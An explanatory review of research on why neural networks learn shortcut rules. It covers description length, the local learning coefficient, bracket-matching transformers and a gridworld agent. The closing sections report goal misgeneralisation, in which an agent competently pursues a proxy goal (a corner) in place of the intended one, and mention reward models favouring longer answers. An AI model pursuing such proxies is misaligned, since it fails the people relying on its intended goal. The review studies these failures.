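Changing the data moved the switch in the expected direction. Networks gave up the colour cue sooner when it was less reliable. With more watermark patterns to memorise, the predicted switch to the watermark comes later, as follows from the formula for N*. The plot's caption instead says that added complexity makes the switch come earlier. This is probably a mistake, since the main text predicts a delay and the caption describes the observed switches as close to the predicted ones.

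### When more data makes a network less robust

Scenario B shows that shortcuts are not always the simpler rules. The rule based on watermarks fails on images from an environment with new patterns, yet it takes more bits to learn than reading the digit. In this scenario, a preference for simple rules keeps the network from learning the shortcut, as long as the dataset is small enough.

Both kinds of shortcut can be present at once. Suppose there are three rules:

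| Rule | Length | Excess bits per label | Cheapest when N is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple shortcut | 200 bits | 0.5 | Below 6,000 |
| Intended rule | 2,000 bits | 0.2 | Between 6,000 and 50,000 |
| Complex shortcut | 12,000 bits | 0 | Above 50,000 |

Below 400 labels, using no rule would take even fewer bits. An ideal compressor would therefore use the intended rule only within a limited range of dataset sizes. Marty and colleagues suggest that limiting the training data could therefore act as regularisation. A designer would have to know roughly where the range lies to apply this, and Marty and colleagues tested its two ends in separate datasets.

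In this theory, collecting more images from the same environments increases N but leaves every slope unchanged. Adding environments in which colour relates differently to the label makes the colour rule fit worse, so the network should stop using it at a smaller N.

The evidence comes from one small type of network on an artificial task, because each point on a learning curve requires training networks from scratch. The researchers also chose cues they could separate cleanly. In ordinary photographs, many cues each partly predict the label, and a network may never rely mainly on one.

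### Earlier results with language models

*Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) had already used prequential lengths to predict shortcuts in language models. The paper starts from an error BERT made after being trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. BERT classified "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer", apparently because the two sentences contain the same words. Yet other researchers could recover who did what to whom from BERT's internal values with over 90% accuracy, so the model relied on a worse cue even though the better information was available.

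Lovering and colleagues proposed that what matters is how easily the model can extract each cue. They measured this with a method from *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), which counts the bits needed to send a feature's labels to someone who has the network's representations. The count depends on both how accurately a classifier can detect the feature and how much effort that takes.

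Their first test used sequences of ten numbers and a small recurrent network. The shortcut was always whether the sequence contained a 2, which took about 0.4 kilobits to learn. The intended cue varied:

| Intended cue | Kilobits to learn it |
|---|---|
| The sequence contains a 1 | 0.29 |
| The first two numbers are the same | 176 |
| Two neighbouring numbers are the same | 242 |
| The first and last numbers are the same | 398 |

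In the initial training data, the two cues always appeared together or not at all. The researchers then replaced some examples with exceptions that contained only the shortcut cue. When the intended cue was the presence of a 1, making 0.1% of the data exceptions was enough to eliminate the network's errors. When the intended cue was that the first and last numbers matched, the network still made errors with a large share of exceptions.

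The two largest lengths in the table, 242 and 398 kilobits, are not the lengths of the rules, since a programmer could write either rule in one line. Both are more than the 200 kilobits it would take to list all 200,000 yes-or-no labels. Lovering and colleagues explain that networks trained on the first small blocks overfitted and made confident wrong predictions on the next ones.

They then tested five language models on telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, using 20 datasets of artificial English. In one dataset, the intended cue was whether the verb agreed with its subject, and the shortcut was whether the noun just before the verb was singular. For each dataset, they found the smallest share of exceptions at which the model solved the task almost perfectly, and compared that share with the lengths of the two cues. Under the two-part formula, with N fixed, the shortcut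 no longer has the shorter total length once its excess bits per label exceed the intended cue's by more than the difference in length divided by N. A harder intended cue should therefore require more exceptions.

| Model | Correlation with the ratio of lengths | Correlation with the difference in lengths |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 | −0.84 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 | −0.73 |
| T5 | −0.67 | −0.74 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 | −0.52 |
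| Recurrent network with GloVe word vectors | −0.58 | −0.58 |

The ratio and the difference both increase as the intended cue gets easier relative to the shortcut, so the negative correlations mean that models needed fewer exceptions when the intended cue was relatively easier. When the intended cue was easier than the shortcut, the models used it even if the training data contained no exceptions. The recurrent network is weaker evidence than it appears from its row, because it could learn the intended cue by itself in only 11 of the 20 datasets. When Lovering and colleagues used average test scores instead of the share of exceptions, its correlation was also only 0.14, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for the other models.

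Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern in GPT-2 models trained with rewards instead of labels (*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*). When the training data contained no exceptions, models earned more reward on the out-of-distribution tests if the intended cue was easier to extract than the shortcut. The researchers left out training runs that failed even on prompts with neither cue, and they tested only one pair of cues at a time.

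### The circularity objection

In all these experiments, the length of a rule summarizes how many examples a network needs to learn it. The finding that networks prefer rules with short lengths could then mean only that networks prefer the rules they learn quickly. This concern applies especially to the work of Lovering and colleagues, who measured the lengths by retraining the entire language model to detect each cue. That process is much the same as the fine-tuning whose outcome they wanted to predict.

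For Marty and colleagues' predictions, a short calculation makes the objection more precise. Let ℓ(n) be the loss, in bits per label, of a network trained on n examples in which only one cue is informative. If we stop training after m examples, the area above the final loss is ∫₀^m [ℓ(n) − ℓ(m)] dn, and encoding N labels costs another N·ℓ(m). The total changes with m at the rate

(N − m)·ℓ′(m).

Since the loss falls with more data, ℓ′ is negative, so the total falls until m = N and rises after that. The candidate with the smallest total for a dataset of size N is therefore the network trained on N examples, and its total is ∫₀^N ℓ(n) dn, the prequential total. This assumes that the network has the same loss on the original data as on the data with the other cues shuffled. Under that assumption, the predicted switch occurs where the two cues' prequential totals are equal. The prediction requires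 only two learning curves and doesn't depend on interpreting the area under them as a measure of simplicity.

The prediction could still have been wrong, because networks could easily have behaved differently. For instance, a network might use whichever cue would give it the lower loss after N examples. Suppose the intended rule takes 1 bit per label for the first 1,000 labels, 0.5 bits for the next 2,000 and none after that, for a total of 2,000 bits. After 3,000 examples, a network trained on this cue alone makes no errors, so under this alternative theory the network would drop the shortcut at 3,000. The prequential totals become equal only at 6,000. If the original prediction is right, the network should follow the shortcut between 3,000 and 6,000 examples, even though it has enough data to learn the intended rule perfectly.

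Shah and colleagues observed something like this with their noisy slab data. The networks relied on the linear feature, although it was less accurate and they could learn the slabs. This counts against the alternative theory but does not cleanly test the prequential one. The researchers did not check whether more data would make the networks switch, and memorised exceptions could also explain the result.

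The relationship between length and preference can also fail, so it is not true by definition. In Shinoda and colleagues' tests on question answering, RoBERTa preferred the first-sentence shortcut even though it took more bits to learn than word matching. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) measured the same kind of length in models after training designed to make them rely less on cues such as word overlap. The bias became easier to extract. If the training worked as intended, the models also used these cues less. This does not contradict Lovering and colleagues' result, because they measured extractability before fine-tuning.

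The watermarks partly avoid this circularity, because the designer can set their complexity through the number of patterns, without training anything. But the number of patterns does not show that the watermark rule is longer than the digit rule in general. A program could store all 100 patterns in 3,200 bits and look up each watermark in the list, and a program for reading handwriting would not obviously be shorter. The ranking in scenario B applies to a small fully connected network, which has to learn the patterns from examples.

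Another reply is to accept the circularity and change the claim. Lovering and colleagues say their description lengths can measure a pretrained network's *inductive bias*, its tendency to favour some rules over others. *Probing as Quantifying the Inductive Bias of Pre-trained Representations* (2021) treats probing in a similar way. On this view, the length measures how well a cue fits a learner, and it is useful if quick tests on separate cues can predict what happens when the cues compete. The length does not explain why a network learns one cue from fewer examples than another.

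The correlations also do not show that a shorter length causes a network to use a cue. Lovering and colleagues suggest first training a language model on an intermediate task, such as parsing, to make grammatical cues easier to extract. If the model then needed fewer exceptions to stop using the shortcut on the original task, that would be evidence of a causal effect.

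## The local learning coefficient, tested on two rules for matching brackets

Like flatness, the *local learning coefficient* (LLC) depends on the parameters around a trained network, and like description length, it counts bits. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *The Local Learning Coefficient* as a complexity measure for neural networks. They built on singular learning theory, which Watanabe developed for statistical models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions. A network with a lower LLC counts as simpler.

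### Counting the parameters near a solution

Take a trained network w* at a local minimum of the loss, and collect all the nearby parameter settings whose loss is less than ε above the minimum. Let V(ε) be the volume of this set. For small ε,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the LLC, c is a constant, and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. When m = 1, the last factor equals 1. Halving ε then multiplies the volume by 2^(−λ), so it takes λ more bits to specify a parameter setting that meets the stricter limit.

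For example, if a model has a single weight w and its loss is w², the loss stays below ε for w between −√ε and √ε. The "volume" is the length of that interval, 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4.

| ε | Length of interval for w² | Length of interval for w⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.63 |
| 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 0.000001 | 0.002 | 0.063 |

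The constant c does not affect the LLC. A loss of 100w² is a hundred times as sharp as w², so its interval is ten times shorter at every ε, but the exponent is still 1/2. When several weights affect the loss separately, their contributions add up. The loss w₁² + w₂² has an LLC of 1, and a third weight with no effect on the loss would add nothing. If the loss rises quadratically in all d directions, λ = d/2. Neural networks can have an LLC much lower than d/2 because many changes to their weights do not change their outputs.

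Lau and colleagues prove that the LLC stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of coordinates near the solution, so the rescaling objection to flatness scores doesn't apply to it. For example, the rescaled two-weight networks whose traces were 4 and 200.02 both have an LLC of 1/2, because the loss rises quadratically in one direction and stays at zero along the curve w₁w₂ = 1.

### What a lower coefficient is worth

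Bayesian statistics gives every parameter setting a probability after n training examples, called the *posterior*. It is proportional to the setting's prior probability times exp(−n·L_n(w)), where L_n is the average training loss. The *free energy* of a region is minus the logarithm of the total weight in it. Around a solution w*, Watanabe's theory gives

F_n = n·L_n(w*) + λ·log n − (m − 1)·log log n + a term that stays bounded.

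The λ·log n term comes from the volume. Settings whose loss is much more than 1/n above the minimum get almost no weight, so the weight of the region is roughly exp(−n·L_n(w*)) times V(1/n). With m = 1, V(1/n) is proportional to n^(−λ), so its negative logarithm is λ·log n plus a constant.

Subtracting the free energies of two solutions A and B gives the log-odds between them:

log [P(A)/P(B)] ≈ n·(L_B − L_A) + (λ_B − λ_A)·log n.

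On perfectly biased data, a shortcut and the intended rule can both reach the lowest possible loss. The first term is then zero, and for large n the posterior favours the solution with the lower LLC.

Suppose A's coefficient is lower by 5 and there are 100,000 examples. At equal loss, A's advantage is 5 × ln(100,000), or about 58 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits), which means odds of 10^25 to 1. But if A's loss is higher by just 0.001 nats per example, the advantage lasts only while the dataset is small:

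| Examples | Gain from the lower LLC | Cost of the higher loss | Net preference for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 34.5 nats | 1 nat | +33.5 |
| 10,000 | 46.1 | 10 | +36.1 |
| 54,500 | 54.5 | 54.5 | 0 |
| 100,000 | 57.6 | 100 | −42.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 69.1 | 1,000 | −930.9 |

This is the same trade-off as in Marty and colleagues' two-part code, except that each rule there had a fixed length. Here the length grows with log n, because more data make it worth stating the weights more precisely.

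Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) prove a direct link between the two in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*. Under some technical conditions, and if the network can represent the true source of the data exactly, a two-part code exists that needs only λ·log n − (m − 1)·log log n nats more than the ideal code, up to a bounded term. Here λ is the coefficient for the whole parameter space, which is the lowest LLC among the exact solutions. The code gives the shortest descriptions to the rules that fill the most parameter space, so the architecture determines which rules have short descriptions, as the choice of a description language would.

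### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can measure these volumes directly in a network with many thousands of weights. Lau and colleagues instead estimate the LLC by sampling networks near the trained one:

1. Start at the trained parameters w*.
2. Take a small gradient step that lowers the loss on a batch of examples.
3. Add a pull back towards w*, with strength γ, and some random noise.
4. Repeat many times, and average the loss of the networks visited.

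The sampler, called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, approximately visits each setting w with probability proportional to exp(−nβ·L_n(w) − (γ/2)·‖w − w*‖²). The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ · [average sampled loss − L_n(w*)].

Without the pull, this gives the right answers for the two one-weight examples. The average loss is 1/(2nβ) for w² and 1/(4nβ) for w⁴, and multiplying by nβ gives 1/2 and 1/4.

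The user has to choose β, γ, the step size and the number of samples. Lau and colleagues set β to 1/log n. Wang and Murfet (2026), whose bracket experiment in *Patterning* is described below, used nβ = 100, γ = 500, a step size of 0.000003 and four runs of 5,000 samples each. With 200,000 training strings, β = 1/log n would have made nβ about 16,400.

These choices affect how much each direction adds to the estimate. If the loss along a direction is μw²/2, that direction contributes ½·nβμ/(nβμ + γ), which is ½·μ/(μ + 5) with Wang and Murfet's settings. A very steep direction contributes almost 1/2, as it should, but one with μ = 5 contributes 1/4, and one with μ = 0.05 only 0.005. Rescaling the weights can also change the estimate, although it doesn't change the exact value. For the two-weight network, these settings would give about 0.22 for the solution with trace 4 and 0.49 for the solution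 with trace 200.02, while the exact value is 1/2 for both.

Lau and colleagues found their estimator accurate on deep linear networks (networks without activation functions) with up to 100 million parameters. Theory gives the exact coefficients for those networks but for few others. Kurumadani (2026) notes in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* that each kind of model generally needs its own mathematical analysis. Kurumadani's formula covers a wider range of three-layer networks but gives only an upper limit, which is sometimes higher than the true value.

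In other networks, researchers can check whether the estimates behave sensibly. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with different settings. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to lower LLC estimates and better test accuracy, even though most of the networks reached a training loss near zero. This fits the idea that the LLC measures a useful kind of simplicity. The experiment doesn't test whether shortcuts have lower LLCs, because accuracy on CIFAR-10's ordinary test images doesn't show whether a network learned a shortcut or the intended rule.

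### Compressing trained language models

Urdshals and colleagues checked the estimates against how compressible the models were. They used models with up to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout training. They compressed the models in several ways, including *quantisation*, which stores each weight with fewer bits, and *factorisation*, which replaces large weight matrices with products of smaller ones. They measured a model's compressibility by how much they could compress it before its loss rose by a chosen amount.

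Models with higher LLC estimates tended to be less compressible. For quantisation, compressibility in bits varied linearly with the estimate for much of training. This is useful evidence because nobody knows the true LLC of a large transformer.

However, quantisation and the LLC estimator are similar methods. Quantisation rounds the weights and the estimator's sampler moves them slightly, and both measure how much the loss rises. Their agreement shows that the LLC estimate tracks how precisely a network's weights must be stated. It is weaker evidence about the simplicity of the rule the weights compute, and the comparison was between models and stages of training, not between two rules that fit the same data.

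### Equal counts or proper nesting

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) created a task where two rules fit the same data. A small transformer reads a string of up to 40 opening and closing brackets and answers True or False. Under the *equal-count* rule, the answer is True if there are as many opening as closing brackets. The *nested* rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones.

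| String | Equal count | Properly nested | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | True | True | Training |
| `()))` | False | False | Training |
| `))((` | True | False | Out-of-distribution test only |

The training data leave out every string with equal counts but wrong nesting. This removes four of the 16 possible strings of four brackets, and the two rules give the same answer on the other 12. If the designers want proper nesting, equal count is the shortcut. It is also slightly shorter to program. A program for either rule can keep a running total of opening minus closing brackets and check that it ends at zero, but the nesting rule also requires checking at every step that the total is not negative.

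The out-of-distribution test consists of 1,000 strings of the missing kind. Accuracy is the share of these strings that a network rejects, so a perfect equal-count network scores 0% and a perfect nested network scores 100%.

Li and colleagues trained 270 transformers, varying the number of layers, the number of attention heads, the random start, the order of the data and the *weight decay*, a setting that pushes weights towards zero. Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings of the training kind. On the missing kind, they differed widely:

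| Layers | Networks | Exactly 0% (equal count) | At least 90% (close to nested) | About 55% (first bracket) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 61 | 0 | 18 |
| 2 | 90 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| 3 | 90 | 5 | 13 | 0 |

The networks in the last column accepted a test string if it began with an opening bracket. That rule gets half of the False training strings wrong, so the networks couldn't have been using it on the training strings. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule was left over from early in training, and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on familiar kinds of strings. The remaining 158 networks had other scores, some close to 0%. Only three of the 270 rejected every test string.

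The shortcut, equal count, was the more common of the two perfect outcomes, mostly because one-layer networks never learned the nested rule. Two-layer networks tended towards nesting, and only 2% scored below 20%. Weight decay, which many people expect to favour simple solutions, moved one- and three-layer networks towards equal count and two-layer networks towards nesting. Li and colleagues conclude that the simplest rule depends on settings such as depth and weight decay.

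The kind of network also affects which rule it learns. Li and colleagues trained LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a string one symbol at a time. All of them scored above 60%, and none learned equal count. This makes sense if a rule's simplicity depends on the architecture, since a network that updates an internal state after each bracket can easily detect when the running total falls below zero.

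Li and colleagues could often predict which rule a transformer followed without using the missing strings. They looked for attention heads that, on ordinary strings, separated the positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from the positions where they did not. Among two- and three-layer networks, 96% of those with such a head scored above 50% on the out-of-distribution test, and the method found 68% of all the networks that scored above 50%. Yet the heads did not always produce the nested behaviour. For one of the two common types of head, replacing the networks' attention with uniform attention made the networks follow the nested rule more closely.

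### Changing the data to change the rule

Wang and Murfet tried to control which rule a transformer learns by changing the LLCs of the two solutions. If raising a solution's LLC makes the posterior less likely to favour it, then training data that raise the LLC of nested solutions should produce more equal-count networks, and data that lower it should produce fewer.

They began with 30 of Li and colleagues' networks and 1,024 random training strings. For each network and string, they estimated the *susceptibility*, which describes how the LLC would change if that string became slightly more common. They then averaged the susceptibilities over the three networks with the highest out-of-distribution accuracy (about 91%) and over the three with the lowest (0% to 11%), and looked for strings where the two averages differed most.

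Two kinds of string stood out:

- **Almost nested.** A properly nested string with two extra closing brackets at the end, such as `(())))`. Wang and Murfet predicted that more of these would raise the LLC of nested solutions relative to equal-count ones.
- **Almost equal.** A string whose counts differ by two and whose running total is below zero at least as often as above it, such as `))()`. More of these should raise the LLC of equal-count solutions relative to nested ones.

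Both rules answer False to all these strings, so adding them doesn't tell the network which rule is correct.

The researchers built two new training sets from the original 100,000 True and 100,000 False strings. For the first, they replaced 36,600 False strings with two copies each of 18,300 almost-nested strings. For the second, they removed 67,100 False strings and added four copies each of 19,000 almost-equal strings. They then trained 100 new networks on each of the three datasets, and separately estimated the LLCs of 15 of the *original* networks on each dataset:

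| Data | LLC of equal-count networks | LLC of nested networks | Mean out-of-distribution accuracy of 100 new networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Baseline | Baseline | 0.310 |
| More almost-nested strings | Hardly changed | Rose substantially | 0.004 |
| More almost-equal strings | Fell | Fell much more | 0.497 |

The first change worked as planned. The LLC rose only for nested networks, and all 100 new networks learned equal count. The second change also moved the new networks in the intended direction, but Wang and Murfet had meant it to make equal count more complex. Instead, both rules became simpler on the new data, and the nested rule simplified more. They suggest this happened because susceptibilities describe the effects of very small changes to the data, and these changes were large. Among 100,000 random strings, only about 500 are almost nested and 3,700 almost equal.

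Wang and Murfet discuss how the LLCs change from one dataset to another, but not which rule has the lower LLC on the original data. The theory suggests that equal count does, since most networks trained on that data follow it, but this inference assumes what the experiment is supposed to test. The experiment shows that changing the data in a way that shifts the difference between the LLCs can also shift which rule networks learn, but it doesn't establish that the shortcut was the simpler rule.

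That shift may have a more ordinary explanation, which is that networks learn whichever cue is easier to detect. In both kinds of added string, the counts differ by two, the smallest nonzero difference possible in a string of even length. But an almost-nested string breaks the nesting condition only at its last two positions, while an almost-equal string can break it at many. Bad nesting is therefore hard to detect in the first dataset and easy to detect in the second, which could move networks in the same two directions whatever their LLCs. Separating the explanations would take a dataset where the LLC favours one rule and ease of detection favours the other.

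### The score depends on the data

The 15 networks' LLC estimates changed with the dataset, even though their weights, and so the rules they followed, stayed the same. Under this measure, whether the nested rule is more complex than equal count therefore depends on which strings the loss includes and how common each kind is, even for one network.

In the exact theory, the learning coefficient λ should depend only on which strings the loss includes, not how often they appear. Suppose a network fits every string perfectly, so changing its weights can raise the loss on a string but never lower it. The first new dataset made almost-nested strings about 70 times as common and left all others at 0.6 to 1 times their old frequency. At every nearby parameter setting, the rise in loss is then between 0.6 and about 70 times what it was. The volume V(ε) on the new data therefore lies between the old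 volumes at roughly ε/70 and ε/0.6. Both are proportional to ε^λ (with the same logarithmic factor, if there is one), so the exponent is unchanged.

The estimates can still change, because they also depend on how steep the loss is. For example, a weight w might affect only almost-nested strings and raise the loss on each of them by 100w². These strings are about 0.25% of the original data and 18% of the new data, so the weight raises the average loss by about 0.25w² on the original data and 18w² on the new data. Its exact contribution to the LLC is 1/2 in both cases, but with Wang and Murfet's settings, the estimated contribution rises from 0.05 to 0.44.

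Real networks don't fit their data perfectly, so this argument is only approximate. It still suggests that much of what changed in the experiment was curvature, and that the estimated LLC is closer to a flatness score than its definition implies. The Bayesian explanation could still be right. Making the loss 70 times steeper along one direction lowers a solution's log-probability by ½·ln 70, or about 2.1 nats, and many such directions together could determine which rule is more probable. But this effect belongs to the bounded term in the free-energy formula, not to λ·log n.

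### From Bayesian odds to gradient descent

The free-energy formula describes a posterior distribution, but the networks came from gradient-based training. Wang and Murfet say the link between the posterior and this kind of training has some theoretical and empirical support but "remains a hypothesis rather than a theorem". They count their own results as further evidence for it.

The results support what the link predicts about the direction of the change, but not what it predicts about how often each rule appears. With 200,000 training strings and equal loss, an LLC lower by 1 would give a solution an advantage of 12.2 nats, or odds of about 200,000 to 1, so nearly every network should learn the same rule. But on the original data, the 100 networks split into two groups, with most following equal count and some following the nested rule. The posterior would produce such a mixture only if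 the terms in the log-odds cancelled to within a few nats.

Chance in training is a simpler explanation. Li and colleagues found that changing only the random initial weights or the order of the data could change a network's out-of-distribution accuracy by more than 90 percentage points. The posterior doesn't depend on either, so it can't explain why two networks trained on the same strings learned different rules, one equal count and the other nesting.

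Wang and Murfet also treat both rules as having zero loss, but two trained networks that both get at least 99% of strings right can easily differ in loss by more than 0.001 nats per string. A difference of 0.001 would add up to 200 nats over the training set, as much as a difference of about 16 in the LLC would contribute.

### Sampling too far from the trained network

An LLC estimate describes a trained network only if the sampled networks still behave like it. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) reports that the standard pull towards the trained weights was too weak to ensure this in Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. The sampler moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. A pull strong enough to preserve the predictions dominated the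 sampling, so the estimate reflected the pull rather than the loss.

This complicates the compression results, which came from models in the same family. The estimates can still correlate with compressibility, but they may describe a wide region around each model, where predictions already differ from the model's own, rather than the local geometry that the definition refers to.

Ji and colleagues kept their own samples inside a region where the predictions stayed nearly the same, and varied the parameters of one component at a time, such as an attention head. They tested Pythia-1B on predicting the correct closing bracket in nested brackets of several types. During training, components whose surroundings became steeper also tended to become more important for the model's predictions, with a median correlation of 0.51. Much of this correlation came from a trend that all the components shared.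 The comparison used ordinary curvature to measure steepness, and they argue that one has to compute both curvature and the LLC to find out whether the LLC adds anything.

Wang and Murfet's transformers are far smaller, with 103,000 to 153,000 parameters, so the same failure might not occur in them. They chose their step size to keep the sampling stable, but this doesn't guarantee that the sampled networks give the same answers as the trained one. The LLC estimate gives a rough indication of whether they do. With nβ = 100, an estimate of 10 would mean that the sampled networks' average loss was 0.1 nats above the trained network's, while guessing True or False at random gives a loss of only 0.69 nats.

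## Simple and complex policies in a gridworld whose goal is often in one corner

In *reinforcement learning*, a network chooses actions, and training makes the actions that lead to reward more likely. The network's *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each possible action in every situation. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) extended the theory behind the LLC to this setting, then estimated the LLC of agents that first learned a shortcut and later dropped it.

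### From loss to regret

A policy's *return* is the reward it collects in an episode, with later rewards counting for less. Its *regret* is how far its expected return falls short of the best possible:

G(w) = R_max − R(w),

where R(w) is the expected return with parameters w. Elliott and colleagues define a posterior that gives less weight to parameters with more regret, and prove that the free-energy formula still holds, with regret in place of the loss and n counting episodes. If policy A has the lower LLC (λ) and policy B has less regret, an ideal learner prefers A until n reaches a value n* at which

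n*/log n* = (λ_B − λ_A)/(G_A − G_B).

An agent's actions affect which episodes it sees, so the proof has to handle a problem that doesn't arise when learning from labels. To estimate one policy's regret from episodes played by another, Elliott and colleagues weight each episode by how much more or less likely the policy being evaluated was to take the same actions. They also assume that an optimal policy gets the best possible return in every episode, which holds if the environment has no randomness after the start. The theorem requires smoother activation functions than the ReLUs in their network, so it applies to their experiment only approximately.

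### Three phases of training

The environment is an open 11 × 11 grid containing a piece of cheese and a mouse that the network controls. The mouse moves up, down, left or right, and the episode ends when it reaches the cheese or runs out of time. Reaching the cheese on step T earns γ^(T−1), where the discount rate γ is slightly below 1, so faster routes earn more.

The cheese is in the top-left corner in some episodes and equally likely to be in any cell in the rest. In the main experiment, the cheese was fixed in the corner in 40% of episodes, and γ was 0.98. One figure caption gives this share as about a third, which doesn't match the stated settings. Going to the cheese is the intended rule, and going to the corner is a shortcut that often works.

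The agents didn't improve steadily. They kept roughly the same policy for long stretches and then changed quickly to another. Elliott and colleagues trained 25 agents from different random starts and estimated the LLC at several points in each phase. The table gives their averages, along with success rates and regrets calculated from the rules of the grid for an ideal version of each policy:

| Phase | Policy | Reaches the cheese | Regret | Mean LLC estimate | Standard deviation |
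|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Move up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 45% | 0.51 | 28 | 6 |
| 2 | Take a shortest path to the corner, through the cheese if possible | 57.5% | 0.37 | 126 | 47 |
| 3 | Take a shortest path to the cheese | 100% | 0 | 329 | 85 |

The policy in phase 2 takes the cheese into account. It reaches any cheese that is above the mouse, to its left, or both, and misses the rest.

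Both the share of corner episodes and the discount rate γ affect which phases appear. If the cheese is always in the corner during training, agents learn to go there and keep doing so even when the cheese is elsewhere in a test. If no episodes favour the corner, agents never develop a policy that favours it. Elliott and colleagues also tried shares from 30% to 60%, with γ at 0.97, 0.98 or 0.99. With γ = 0.99 and corner shares of 30% or 40%, agents went directly from phase 1 to phase 3, and with γ = 0.98 and a share of 30%, some agents did. When γ is close to 1, slow routes reduce the discounted reward less, so an agent gains less by replacing its random moves with a shortest path to the corner.

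Fewer corner episodes also delayed phase 2. With γ = 0.98, a simple linear formula predicts that phase 2 begins after about 850 training updates when 60% of episodes are corner episodes, and after about 990 when 40% are. In an earlier version of the paper, some agents trained with 53% corner episodes and γ = 0.99 hadn't reached phase 3 when training ended after 5 billion environment steps.

### Whether the corner policy is simpler

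The corner policy's LLC estimate is, on average, about 200 lower than the direct policy's. This gap is large compared with the variation between agents, although a single agent with an estimate of around 200 could be in either phase. Elliott and colleagues chose this combination of settings because it gave the highest proportion of runs with both transitions, so the averages describe conditions selected to show the pattern clearly.

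The weights grew steadily in size throughout training, with no jumps between phases, so their size alone doesn't explain the changes in the estimates. The estimates fell gradually late in phase 3, while the policy stayed about the same. Elliott and colleagues interpret this as a sign that training found simpler ways to represent the same policy.

It is harder to tell whether the estimates measure complexity separately from regret. With these settings, the estimate is 1,000 times the sampled networks' average rise in regret, so an estimate of 329 means that their average regret was about 0.33, nearly as much as the corner policy's 0.37. As a group, they no longer went straight to the cheese. Ji and colleagues found the same problem in Pythia-1B.

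A good policy's return can also fall further. The best possible return in this grid is about 0.86, and the corner policy earns about 0.49. Since return can't fall below zero, the LLC estimate can't exceed about 490 for a corner network but can reach 860 for a direct network. This difference alone could produce some increase in the estimate as regret falls.

Elliott and colleagues also considered the worry that the LLC estimate might be a linear function of regret. They compared the three phases in 23 agents and rejected a linear relationship (p = 0.0001). Based on the ideal regrets in the table, the estimate rises by about 700 for each unit decrease in regret in the first transition and about 540 in the second. The test doesn't rule out a nonlinear relationship.

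To remove the difference in regret, Elliott and colleagues estimated the LLC again using only episodes with the cheese in the corner, where the corner policy and the direct policy are both optimal. These episodes are perfectly biased data, so this comparison matters most for whether the shortcut is simpler. The transition between the two phases often showed up as a spike in the estimate or a sudden change in its slope, which suggests that the network changes internally in a way that its regret on those episodes doesn't reflect. However, the estimates varied much more than the earlier ones, both within a phase and between agents, and they don't establish that the corner policy has a lower LLC when both policies fit.

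### Goal misgeneralisation

*Goal misgeneralisation* happens when an agent remains competent in new situations but pursues a proxy for the intended goal. For example, a mouse that efficiently finds its way to an empty corner has misgeneralised its goal, while one that bumps into walls has only failed to generalise. Elliott and colleagues note that stopping training after about 2,000 updates would have left an agent that competently pursues the proxy. They infer that training can favour a simple proxy policy over the intended one when the difference in regret is small enough relative to the difference in complexity. They suggest that similar reasoning could apply to reward models that learn to score longer answers higher, but they don't test this.

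As this account predicts, the simpler policy comes first, but the corner phase lasts far longer than predicted. With the averages in the table, (λ_B − λ_A)/(G_A − G_B) is about 203/0.37, or roughly 540, and the formula then gives n* ≈ 4,600 episodes. Each training update used 9,600 episodes, so an ideal learner would have preferred the direct policy before the first update finished. The agents were still heading for the corner after 2,000 updates, or about 19 million episodes. Elliott and colleagues assume only that n is related in some way to the amount of training, and they call the link between their posterior and gradient-based training an open problem.

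Part of the difficulty is that reward has no natural unit, so n*, the number of episodes at which complexity stops mattering, depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. A loss in nats doesn't have this problem, because it is a negative log-probability, which fixes how much complexity a given improvement is worth. If the reward for the cheese were 0.001 instead of 1, the exact LLCs would stay the same, but n* would rise from 4,600 to about 8.7 million. The order of the policies by return wouldn't change, and training would change little, because the optimiser used here (Adam) rescales its gradients.

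A simpler explanation for the corner phase is that going up and left is easy to discover and quickly leads to reward. The walls stop the mouse from overshooting, so even random moves up and left eventually reach the corner. Putting the favoured cell in the middle of the grid would remove this advantage without changing how often it contains the goal.

### Choosing training levels by regret

Agents can also keep a proxy goal because the episodes that expose it are too rare. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues studied this in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), using mazes where the cheese is usually in the corner. They call each arrangement of walls, mouse and cheese a *level*. A level is *distinguishing* if an agent can pursue the proxy perfectly and still do badly at the intended goal.

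The paper compares two training objectives. The usual one maximises average return over a fixed mix of levels. The other minimises regret on the levels where the agent's regret is highest, as if an opponent were choosing them. Since training rarely finds an exactly optimal policy, the paper assumes that the final policy is within some margin ε of the best value.

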